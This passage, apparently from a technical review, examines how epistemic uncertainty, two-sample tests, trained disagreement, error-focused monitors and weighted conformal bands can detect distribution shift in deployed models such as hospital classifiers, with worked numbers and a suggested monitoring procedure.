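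| Tables with added noise | Covariate and concept | Epistemic, auxiliary models | Up to 1.5 and 2.9 times | – | Ranked less well than by total entropy, without shift |
| Advertisements | Covariate and concept | Total uncertainty, seven methods | – | – | Ensembles best, then MC dropout |
| Alzheimer's patients | New cohort, mixed | Epistemic, five bootstrap models | 1.21 to 1.47 times | – | Rank correlation 0.318 |
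| Faces from RAF-DB | New collection, mixed | Epistemic, five fine-tuned networks | – | AUROC 0.538 | – |
| Retinal images | New collections, mixed | Apparently test-time augmentation | – | – | AUROC above 0.83 |
| Time series | New domains | Spread of encoder features | Rose with distance, with reversals | – | Useful for a shortlist |
| Newsgroup posts | New topics, no right answer | Total entropy | Consistent rise only for ensembles | – | – |
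| House numbers among photographs | No right answer | Epistemic, five networks | Not systematically higher | – | – |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. The clearest rises are averages, while the weak results on faces are AUROCs. One can translate between them if the logarithm of uncertainty is normally distributed with the same standard deviation $s$ in both populations. With a ratio of averages $R$, the AUROC is then

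$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\ln R}{s\sqrt2}\right).$$

For 176 images that show no face, Inoshita and Ueno report that average epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.104 to 0.232, a ratio of 2.2, and that the AUROC was 0.754. These values imply a spread $s$ of about 0.83. If the Alzheimer's data had the same spread, their ratios of 1.21, 1.34 and 1.47 would correspond to AUROCs of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.63. The spread among patients may be quite different, but the clinical result is not necessarily stronger than the results on distorted faces.

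The type of outcome, numerical or categorical, may explain why aleatoric uncertainty stayed level in the Alzheimer's study but rose with epistemic uncertainty on faces. Distorting a photograph removes information, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise somewhat. Classification also links the two measures mathematically. If two networks give a class log odds of −1 and 1, their probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, and the mutual information is 0.16 bits. If the log odds are 3 and 5, they still differ by 2, but the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, and the mutual information is only 0.013 bits. Anything that makes the networks less confident can therefore raise measured epistemic uncertainty even if their log odds are no further apart. The variance formula for numerical outcomes doesn't link the two measures in this way.

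The link does not always hold, however. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues found that the cases with the highest aleatoric uncertainty tended to have low epistemic uncertainty. They suggest this happens because the auxiliary models all make similar, low-confidence predictions where classes overlap heavily.

Calibration results can also conflict because a model that is underconfident on familiar data becomes better calibrated when its accuracy falls. This may have happened to VIP, a feature-selection method, in the noise experiment. With VIP limited to 30 per cent of the features, the strongest noise lowered its accuracy from 0.68 to 0.61, but its expected calibration error improved from 0.23 to 0.12.

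The face results also differed from those of Ovadia and colleagues, who found that ensembles did better than temperature scaling under strong shift. On faces at the highest severity, a single network with temperature scaling had a calibration error of 0.151, compared with 0.170 for the ensemble. The five face models all started from the same pretrained weights, which may have made them more alike than networks trained from scratch. Only the single network had a correction fitted to held-out data, so a fairer comparison would apply temperature scaling to the ensemble as well.

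## Using uncertainty as an alarm in deployment

A hospital could use a model's uncertainty as an alarm in two ways. It could refer a patient to a doctor whenever the model's uncertainty about that patient exceeds a threshold. Or it could count how many patients exceed the threshold each week and investigate when the count is unusually large. The weekly count can show that the population has changed even when the uncertainty estimate is too weak to pick out individual unfamiliar patients.

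### One input or a whole population

Suppose a threshold flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs and 30 per cent of shifted ones, and 2 per cent of all inputs are shifted. Among 10,000 inputs, 200 are shifted, and the threshold flags 60 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 familiar inputs, so only 60 of the 550 flags, or 11 per cent, are correct. Even if the threshold flagged all 200 shifted inputs, only 29 per cent of the flags would be correct, because the 490 false ones would remain.

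In a batch of 200 inputs, of which 20 per cent are shifted, we expect 12 flags from the 40 shifted inputs and 8 from the 160 familiar ones, or 20 in total. An unshifted batch would have 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The shifted batch's expected count is therefore about 3.2 standard deviations above that average, although nobody can tell which of the 20 flagged inputs are shifted.

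In general, let $f$ be the share of familiar inputs that the threshold flags, $t$ the share of shifted inputs that it flags, and $\delta$ the share of a batch of $n$ inputs that is shifted. The expected excess, in standard deviations, is

$$z=\frac{\delta\,(t-f)\sqrt n}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}.$$

If only 2 per cent of the batch is shifted, as in the example of single flags, the batch needs about 20,000 inputs to reach the same 3.2 standard deviations. The next table shows how both uses depend on the AUROC. It assumes that the logarithm of uncertainty is normally distributed with the same spread in both populations, and that the threshold flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs.

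| AUROC | Shifted inputs flagged | Correct flags, if 2% of inputs are shifted | Batch size for $z=3$, if 20% are shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 7% | 3% | 40,000 |
| 0.70 | 18% | 7% | 600 |
| 0.79 | 31% | 11% | 160 |
| 0.90 | 57% | 19% | 40 |

The two lowest values are close to the ones Inoshita and Ueno found for faces from another collection and for strongly distorted faces. At 0.54, flags on single photographs are almost useless. But if every photograph came from the other collection, about 1,600 would be enough to reach three standard deviations.

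About one in 375 unshifted batches of 200 has 20 or more flags by chance, so a hospital that checked one batch a day would get roughly one false alarm a year. This assumes that the inputs are independent. If each patient contributed five scans that were always flagged together or not at all, the variance of the count would be five times as large, and an excess of 3.2 standard deviations would be only 1.5.

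### Errors an alarm can make

An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty can miss a harmful change or respond to a harmless one.

- Concept shift can go unnoticed. If a new treatment raises the recovery rate among patients with identical records from 60 to 80 per cent, the model's uncertainties stay the same.
- A group missing from training may differ in a variable that the model does not receive, like the unmarried mothers in shifted IHDP.
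- Through feature collapse, an unfamiliar input can get the same uncertainty as a familiar one.
- Uncertainty may rise although the predictions remain accurate, because an irrelevant input has changed or because the relation that the model learned continues beyond its training range.

In the example of the new treatment, an alarm that uses only inputs cannot detect the change; detecting it requires outcomes. If $p(x)$ stays the same, any quantity computed from the inputs and a fixed model has the same distribution before and after the change.

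People can also tamper with an alarm. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while keeping its accuracy high. His proposed defence combines an audit of the model's calibration with cryptographic proof that the provider ran the model as stated.

### Deferral when the shift grows

Researchers call a model that withholds some of its predictions a selective classifier. If its overall accuracy is $a$ and it answers a share $c$ of cases, its accuracy on the answered cases can be at most

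$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

If a model with an accuracy of 80 per cent answers only 90 of 100 cases, it can be right on at most 80 of those 90, or 89 per cent. If it is right on 84 per cent of the cases it answers, it falls 5 percentage points short of this ideal. Rabanser averages this gap over all values of $c$, the fraction of cases answered.

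Rabanser tested how the gap between selective accuracy and the ideal changes under three kinds of covariate shift. In simulated data with two interlocking half-moons, he sheared, rotated or moved the points. He also used the distorted photographs of CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for cancer detection whose test images come from a different hospital. The gap widened as the shift grew. Rabanser concludes that deferral no longer isolates the easy cases and that anyone deploying a selective classifier should add shift detection or a more robust ranking.

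The recommendation is sound, but a growing gap does not by itself prove that the ranking has become worse. If a model deferred cases at random, its accuracy on the answered cases would stay at $a$, and the average gap would be

$$\int_0^1\big(\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c)-a\big)\,dc=-a\ln a.$$

This is 0.05 at an accuracy of 95 per cent and 0.31 at 60 per cent, so a ranking that kept the same quality relative to chance would have a gap about six times as large after such a fall in accuracy. Rabanser also gives an upper limit on the part of the gap due to shift. The limit grows with the distance between the two distributions, but that doesn't mean that every larger shift has a larger gap. His default score was the highest class probability of a single network, so the result concerns total uncertainty.

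Calibrating the probabilities does little for the ranking. For a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but the average gap only from 0.086 to 0.085. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap to 0.065, because averaging changes the order of the cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) warn against histogram binning in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, the published paper version of this work, because this calibration method gives many cases the same score and so makes the choice among them arbitrary. They also note that their analysis counts every mistake equally, whereas in medicine a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

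With a fixed threshold, the number of deferred cases can change sharply when the patients change. In the earlier example, a clinic that received 200 familiar patients would defer about 10, but if all 200 were shifted it would defer about 60, perhaps more than its doctors could review. In his study of retinal images, Maganti compares a fixed threshold with one computed for each image from percentiles of its own uncertainties. Together with test-time augmentation, the image-specific threshold removed about 80 per cent of errors by deferring 25 per cent of pixels. However, a threshold set at a fixed percentile of each image's uncertainties flags the same share of every image, familiar or not, so the number of flags cannot serve as an alarm.

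### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test calculates how likely the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of applying such tests to images. The tests lose power when each image has thousands of pixels, so the researchers first reduced every image to a short list of numbers. They tried principal components, random projections, autoencoders and the class probabilities of a classifier already trained on familiar images.

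For each number in the list, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the cumulative distributions $F_p$ and $F_q$ of the familiar and new images:

$$Z=\sup_z\,|F_p(z)-F_q(z)|.$$

Testing each of the $K$ numbers per image gives $K$ chances of a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues declared a shift only if the smallest p-value was below $0.05/K$, which is 0.005 for a classifier with ten classes. They tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The shifts, such as added noise or the removal of one class, affected between a tenth and all of the images. Overall, the tests on the classifier's probabilities performed best.

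This is encouraging for uncertainty alarms, because total uncertainty is a function of the same probabilities. A two-sample test can also detect changes that a count of high values would miss. At the clinic with no older patients, average uncertainty falls, so a count of flags would not raise an alarm, but a test on the whole distribution could detect the change. The test will still miss a shift that does not change the numbers it compares. Rabanser and colleagues expect such cases to be very rare unless someone constructs them on purpose, but feature collapse can cause them in ordinary training.

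They also trained a domain classifier to distinguish familiar images from new ones and measured its accuracy on images not used to train it. If it is right on 60 of 100 images, when guessing would give 50, the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. The classifier also ranks the images by how typical they are of the new population, which helps people see what has changed, but the test does not establish whether any particular image is unfamiliar.

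Rabanser and colleagues suggest judging whether the shift is harmful by labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new population and checking the original model's accuracy on them. This requires few labels but underestimates accuracy on the new population if errors concentrate among the most unusual images. For example, a model might be wrong on half of the 30 most unusual images but on only 15 per cent of the new population overall.

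### Training models to disagree

Ensemble training does not push the members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, instead train new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. If a classifier can do both, the training data did not determine the predictions for that batch. The method thus searches for the disagreement that defines epistemic uncertainty, rather than relying on random initialization to produce it.

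A flexible classifier can learn to disagree with the model on some familiar inputs as well, so the test needs a baseline from batches of held-out familiar cases. Suppose the new classifiers disagree with the model on at most 6 of 50 cases in 95 per cent of familiar batches. If they disagree on 15 of 50 cases in a new batch, the test raises an alarm.

The results below come from the CIFAR run published with the code. The entropy version compares the entropy of the new classifiers' predictions instead of their rate of disagreement. The AUROC here measures how well the test separates whole batches.

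| Inputs in the batch | Shifted batches detected, disagreement | AUROC, disagreement | Shifted batches detected, entropy | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 0.80 | 35% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 54% | 0.90 | 56% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 83% | 0.98 | 92% | 0.98 |

Fifty inputs are few for a test of this kind, but the user must keep the training data and train new classifiers for every batch. Ginsberg and colleagues define a harmful covariate shift as one that may weaken the model's performance. "May" is accurate because their test shows only that other predictions were compatible with the training data, and the deployed model's predictions could still be correct.

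### Monitors aimed at errors

Some researchers would rather detect errors than unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the inputs on which it is correct, and the perfect monitor as one that rejects everything outside this scope. The scope excludes familiar inputs that the model gets wrong and includes unfamiliar ones that it gets right.

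More recent work on monitoring without labels has adopted this aim. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions, whatever distribution the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-assisted aircraft landing, treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. These monitors run without labels, but their developers need labelled mistakes to test them, and a future shift may cause different kinds of mistakes.

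Since the scope depends on the model, a monitor that works for one model may fail for its successor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar images on models trained in different ways. The pairing of model and detector accounted for over 20 per cent of the variance in performance, beyond the separate effects of each. Training methods that raised accuracy on familiar images sometimes made detection worse. A detector's published AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a different model.

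A monitor can also examine the model's internal features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. The paper proposes discarding a prediction when the features that normally support it are absent, even if the image looks ordinary and the output is confident. This could catch some errors on which the members of an ensemble would agree.

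Input and output monitors can complement each other. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) classifies recordings of electrical activity in the brain. A detector of unfamiliar recordings protected against confident mistakes on them, while the classifier's own confidence helped reject doubtful familiar recordings. Using both gave the best accuracy, whether or not the test set included unfamiliar recordings, but the system then answered fewer cases.

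### Conformal bands that widen as support runs out

In the airfoil experiment, weighting past cases by the density ratio restored the coverage that an unweighted method had lost. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) extends weighted conformal methods from intervals to whole predictive distributions. For each value $y$, the method gives lower and upper limits on the probability that the outcome is at most $y$.

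In the simplest version, the method groups similar cases into bins and estimates this probability by the weighted share of outcomes at or below $y$ in the new case's bin. The new case belongs to the bin too, but its outcome is unknown. Counting it as above $y$ gives the lower limit, and counting it as at or below $y$ gives the upper one. If the past cases have weights $w_i$ and the new case has weight $w_{\text{new}}$, the limits differ by

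$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\text{new}}}.$$

With 100 past cases of weight 1 and a new case of weight 1, the difference is 0.01. If the new case is of a kind that has become 50 times as common, while the past cases in its bin still have weight 1, the difference is 0.33. As cases like the new one vanish from the past data, the difference approaches 1, and the band approaches the full range from 0 to 1.

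The user must usually estimate the weights, which requires unlabelled inputs from the new population. Jonkers and Ziegel allow each true weight to lie within a range around its estimate and take the widest band these ranges permit. Suppose that 50 of the 100 past outcomes are at or below $y$ and all the estimated weights are 1. If the weights are exactly right, the band runs from 0.495 to 0.505. If each weight could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, the band runs from 0.20 to 0.80, so uncertainty about the shift can widen the band far more than the missing outcome does.

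If the ranges contain the true weights with 95 per cent probability, the band contains a calibrated predictive distribution with at least that probability. Jonkers and Ziegel regard the band's width as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, although it does not come from disagreement among models. In their experiments, bands widened under stronger shifts and narrowed with more data. The weights depend only on the inputs, so a harmless shift can widen the band. The theory also covers concept shift when the weights are known, but estimating those weights requires outcomes from the new population.

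The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the user needs | What it can detect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on epistemic uncertainty | One new input and held-out familiar cases | Inputs on which fitted models disagree | Many false flags when shift is rare |
| Two-sample test | A batch of new inputs and a familiar sample | Any change visible in the chosen numbers | No information about harm |
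| Trained disagreement | A batch of new inputs, the training data and repeated training | Batches whose predictions the data did not settle | Disagreement need not mean error |
| Monitor aimed at errors | One new input and labelled mistakes for development | Inputs that resemble known failures | New kinds of failure |
| Weighted conformal band | Labelled past cases and unlabelled new inputs | Inputs with little support in past data | Wrong under unrecognised concept shift |
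| Random sample of new outcomes | Labels | Any change in accuracy, including concept shift | Cost and delay |

### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot detect inputs from outside the training distribution. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is right, not whether the input comes from another distribution, and training only on familiar inputs does not require a model to learn to tell the difference. Their argument conflicts with a common view, presented in the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), that detecting such inputs requires accurate epistemic uncertainty because a model cannot make correct predictions on them.

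Their evidence shows that a classifier can be uncertain about familiar images and can give unfamiliar images nearly the same features as familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, so the distance between features separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds on total uncertainty that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted over 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, on average.

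Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, no uncertainty about the model's parameters remains, so epistemic uncertainty disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to fixed features for three classes. As the training set grew, detection became worse and approached that of a single network.

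The argument holds for models in which enough familiar data determine the predictions everywhere, such as a linear layer on a fixed set of features that all vary in training. It does not hold for every model. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 1 keeps 63 per cent of its prior variance at a distance of 1 from a point observed a million times, and nearly all of it at a distance of 3. Bayesian linear regression likewise keeps its prior variance in any direction that never varies in training. In such models the uncertainty persists because of the prior, which we cannot check against the familiar data.

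Estimating how common an input was in training does not solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar density ranks inputs as more suspicious the farther they are from 0, so −2 ranks as high as 2, though unfamiliar inputs hardly ever fall there. Its AUROC is 0.86. Li and colleagues point out that a badly wrong model, with its mean far to the left, does better. It ranks inputs by $x$ itself, which gives the best possible AUROC, 0.92.

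The ideal score is the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one, here $e^{2x-2}$. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend such likelihood ratios as a principled method. Li and colleagues' formula contains the same ratio, so the practical dispute is over where the unfamiliar density comes from. Someone has to guess that density for a single strange input, but a domain classifier can estimate the ratio from a batch of inputs from a new hospital. The objection is therefore much weaker against tests of whole populations.

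Other replies concern the evidence. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts the conceptual point but finds that a widely used benchmark had included a class from the training data among the unfamiliar ones. Correcting this raised one AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so the benchmark error caused some of the reported failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and found that mutual information separated unfamiliar images best. It adds that this result may depend on the shift and the evaluation. A useful AUROC on one benchmark does not contradict Li and colleagues, who argue only that uncertainty is not reliable in general for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

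Most of their experiments involve new classes, so none of the labels the model can choose is correct. Under covariate shift, the labels remain valid, and they argue that a good model should often generalise instead of raising an alarm. A network trained on CIFAR-10 to be uncertain about a set of outside images lost over 10 per cent in accuracy on images with covariate shift. However, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested detectors on synthetic images with graded covariate shift, and many of their scores rose as the shift increased.

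Deferral depends on whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, and epistemic uncertainty can help identify likely errors even when it is a poor guide to where the input came from. On shifted IHDP, deferring the children with the most uncertain predictions reduced errors, although nobody had measured how well uncertainty separated shifted inputs from familiar ones. The objection is strongest against a user who takes low uncertainty as proof that an input is familiar.

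### A procedure for deployment

The following steps combine these methods. The numbers are examples.

1. Fix the threshold on unshifted cases that played no part in training, for example at the value that 5 per cent of them exceed. With 200 such cases, the true share of familiar inputs above the threshold has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and with 2,000 about 0.5. If the true share were 8 per cent, an unshifted batch of 200 would have 16 flags on average instead of 10.
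2. Test the alarm on several built shifts, using the model that will be deployed. Include a mild tilt, a missing interval, a missing group and a shift in an irrelevant input. For each, record how many shifted cases exceed the threshold and how often the model is wrong on those that do not. Add a concept shift with unchanged inputs to confirm that the alarm cannot detect it. Repeat the tests whenever the model changes.
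3. Run a test on the inputs alongside the uncertainty alarm, such as a domain classifier or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each covariate. If each of the two alarms has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per batch, the chance that at least one goes off in an unshifted batch is at most 2 per cent.
4. After an alarm from either, label a small random sample of the new cases and, separately, some of the most unusual ones. The random sample estimates the error rate in the new population, and the unusual cases help to find the cause.
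5. Label a few random cases at regular intervals even without an alarm, because concept shift may not cause one.

The size of the random sample determines how small a rise in the error rate it can reveal. If the usual error rate is 10 per cent, 50 labelled cases contain 5 errors on average. A rise to 30 per cent would produce about 15, which is 4.7 standard deviations above the usual average. A rise to 15 per cent would produce only 7 or 8, which could easily happen by chance. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs about 250 labels to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that smaller rise.

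The combination of alarms suggests where to look.

| Test on the inputs | Uncertainty alarm | Likely explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No large covariate shift, but possibly concept shift | Continue routine labelling |
| Alarm | No alarm | Harmless shift, a shift to easier cases, feature collapse or a hidden variable | Label a random sample |
| No alarm | Alarm | A small group of difficult cases, or chance | Inspect the flagged cases and take another batch |
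| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs that the training data covered poorly | Defer the flagged cases and label a random sample |

An alarm from the input test alone deserves as much attention as an alarm from both tests, because errors on which the models agree fall into that case. If the labelled sample shows a higher error rate, the hospital can send the affected group to doctors while it collects outcomes for retraining. If the error rate is unchanged, the hospital can keep using the model and add the new cases to the familiar sample, so the same harmless shift doesn't set off the input test every week.
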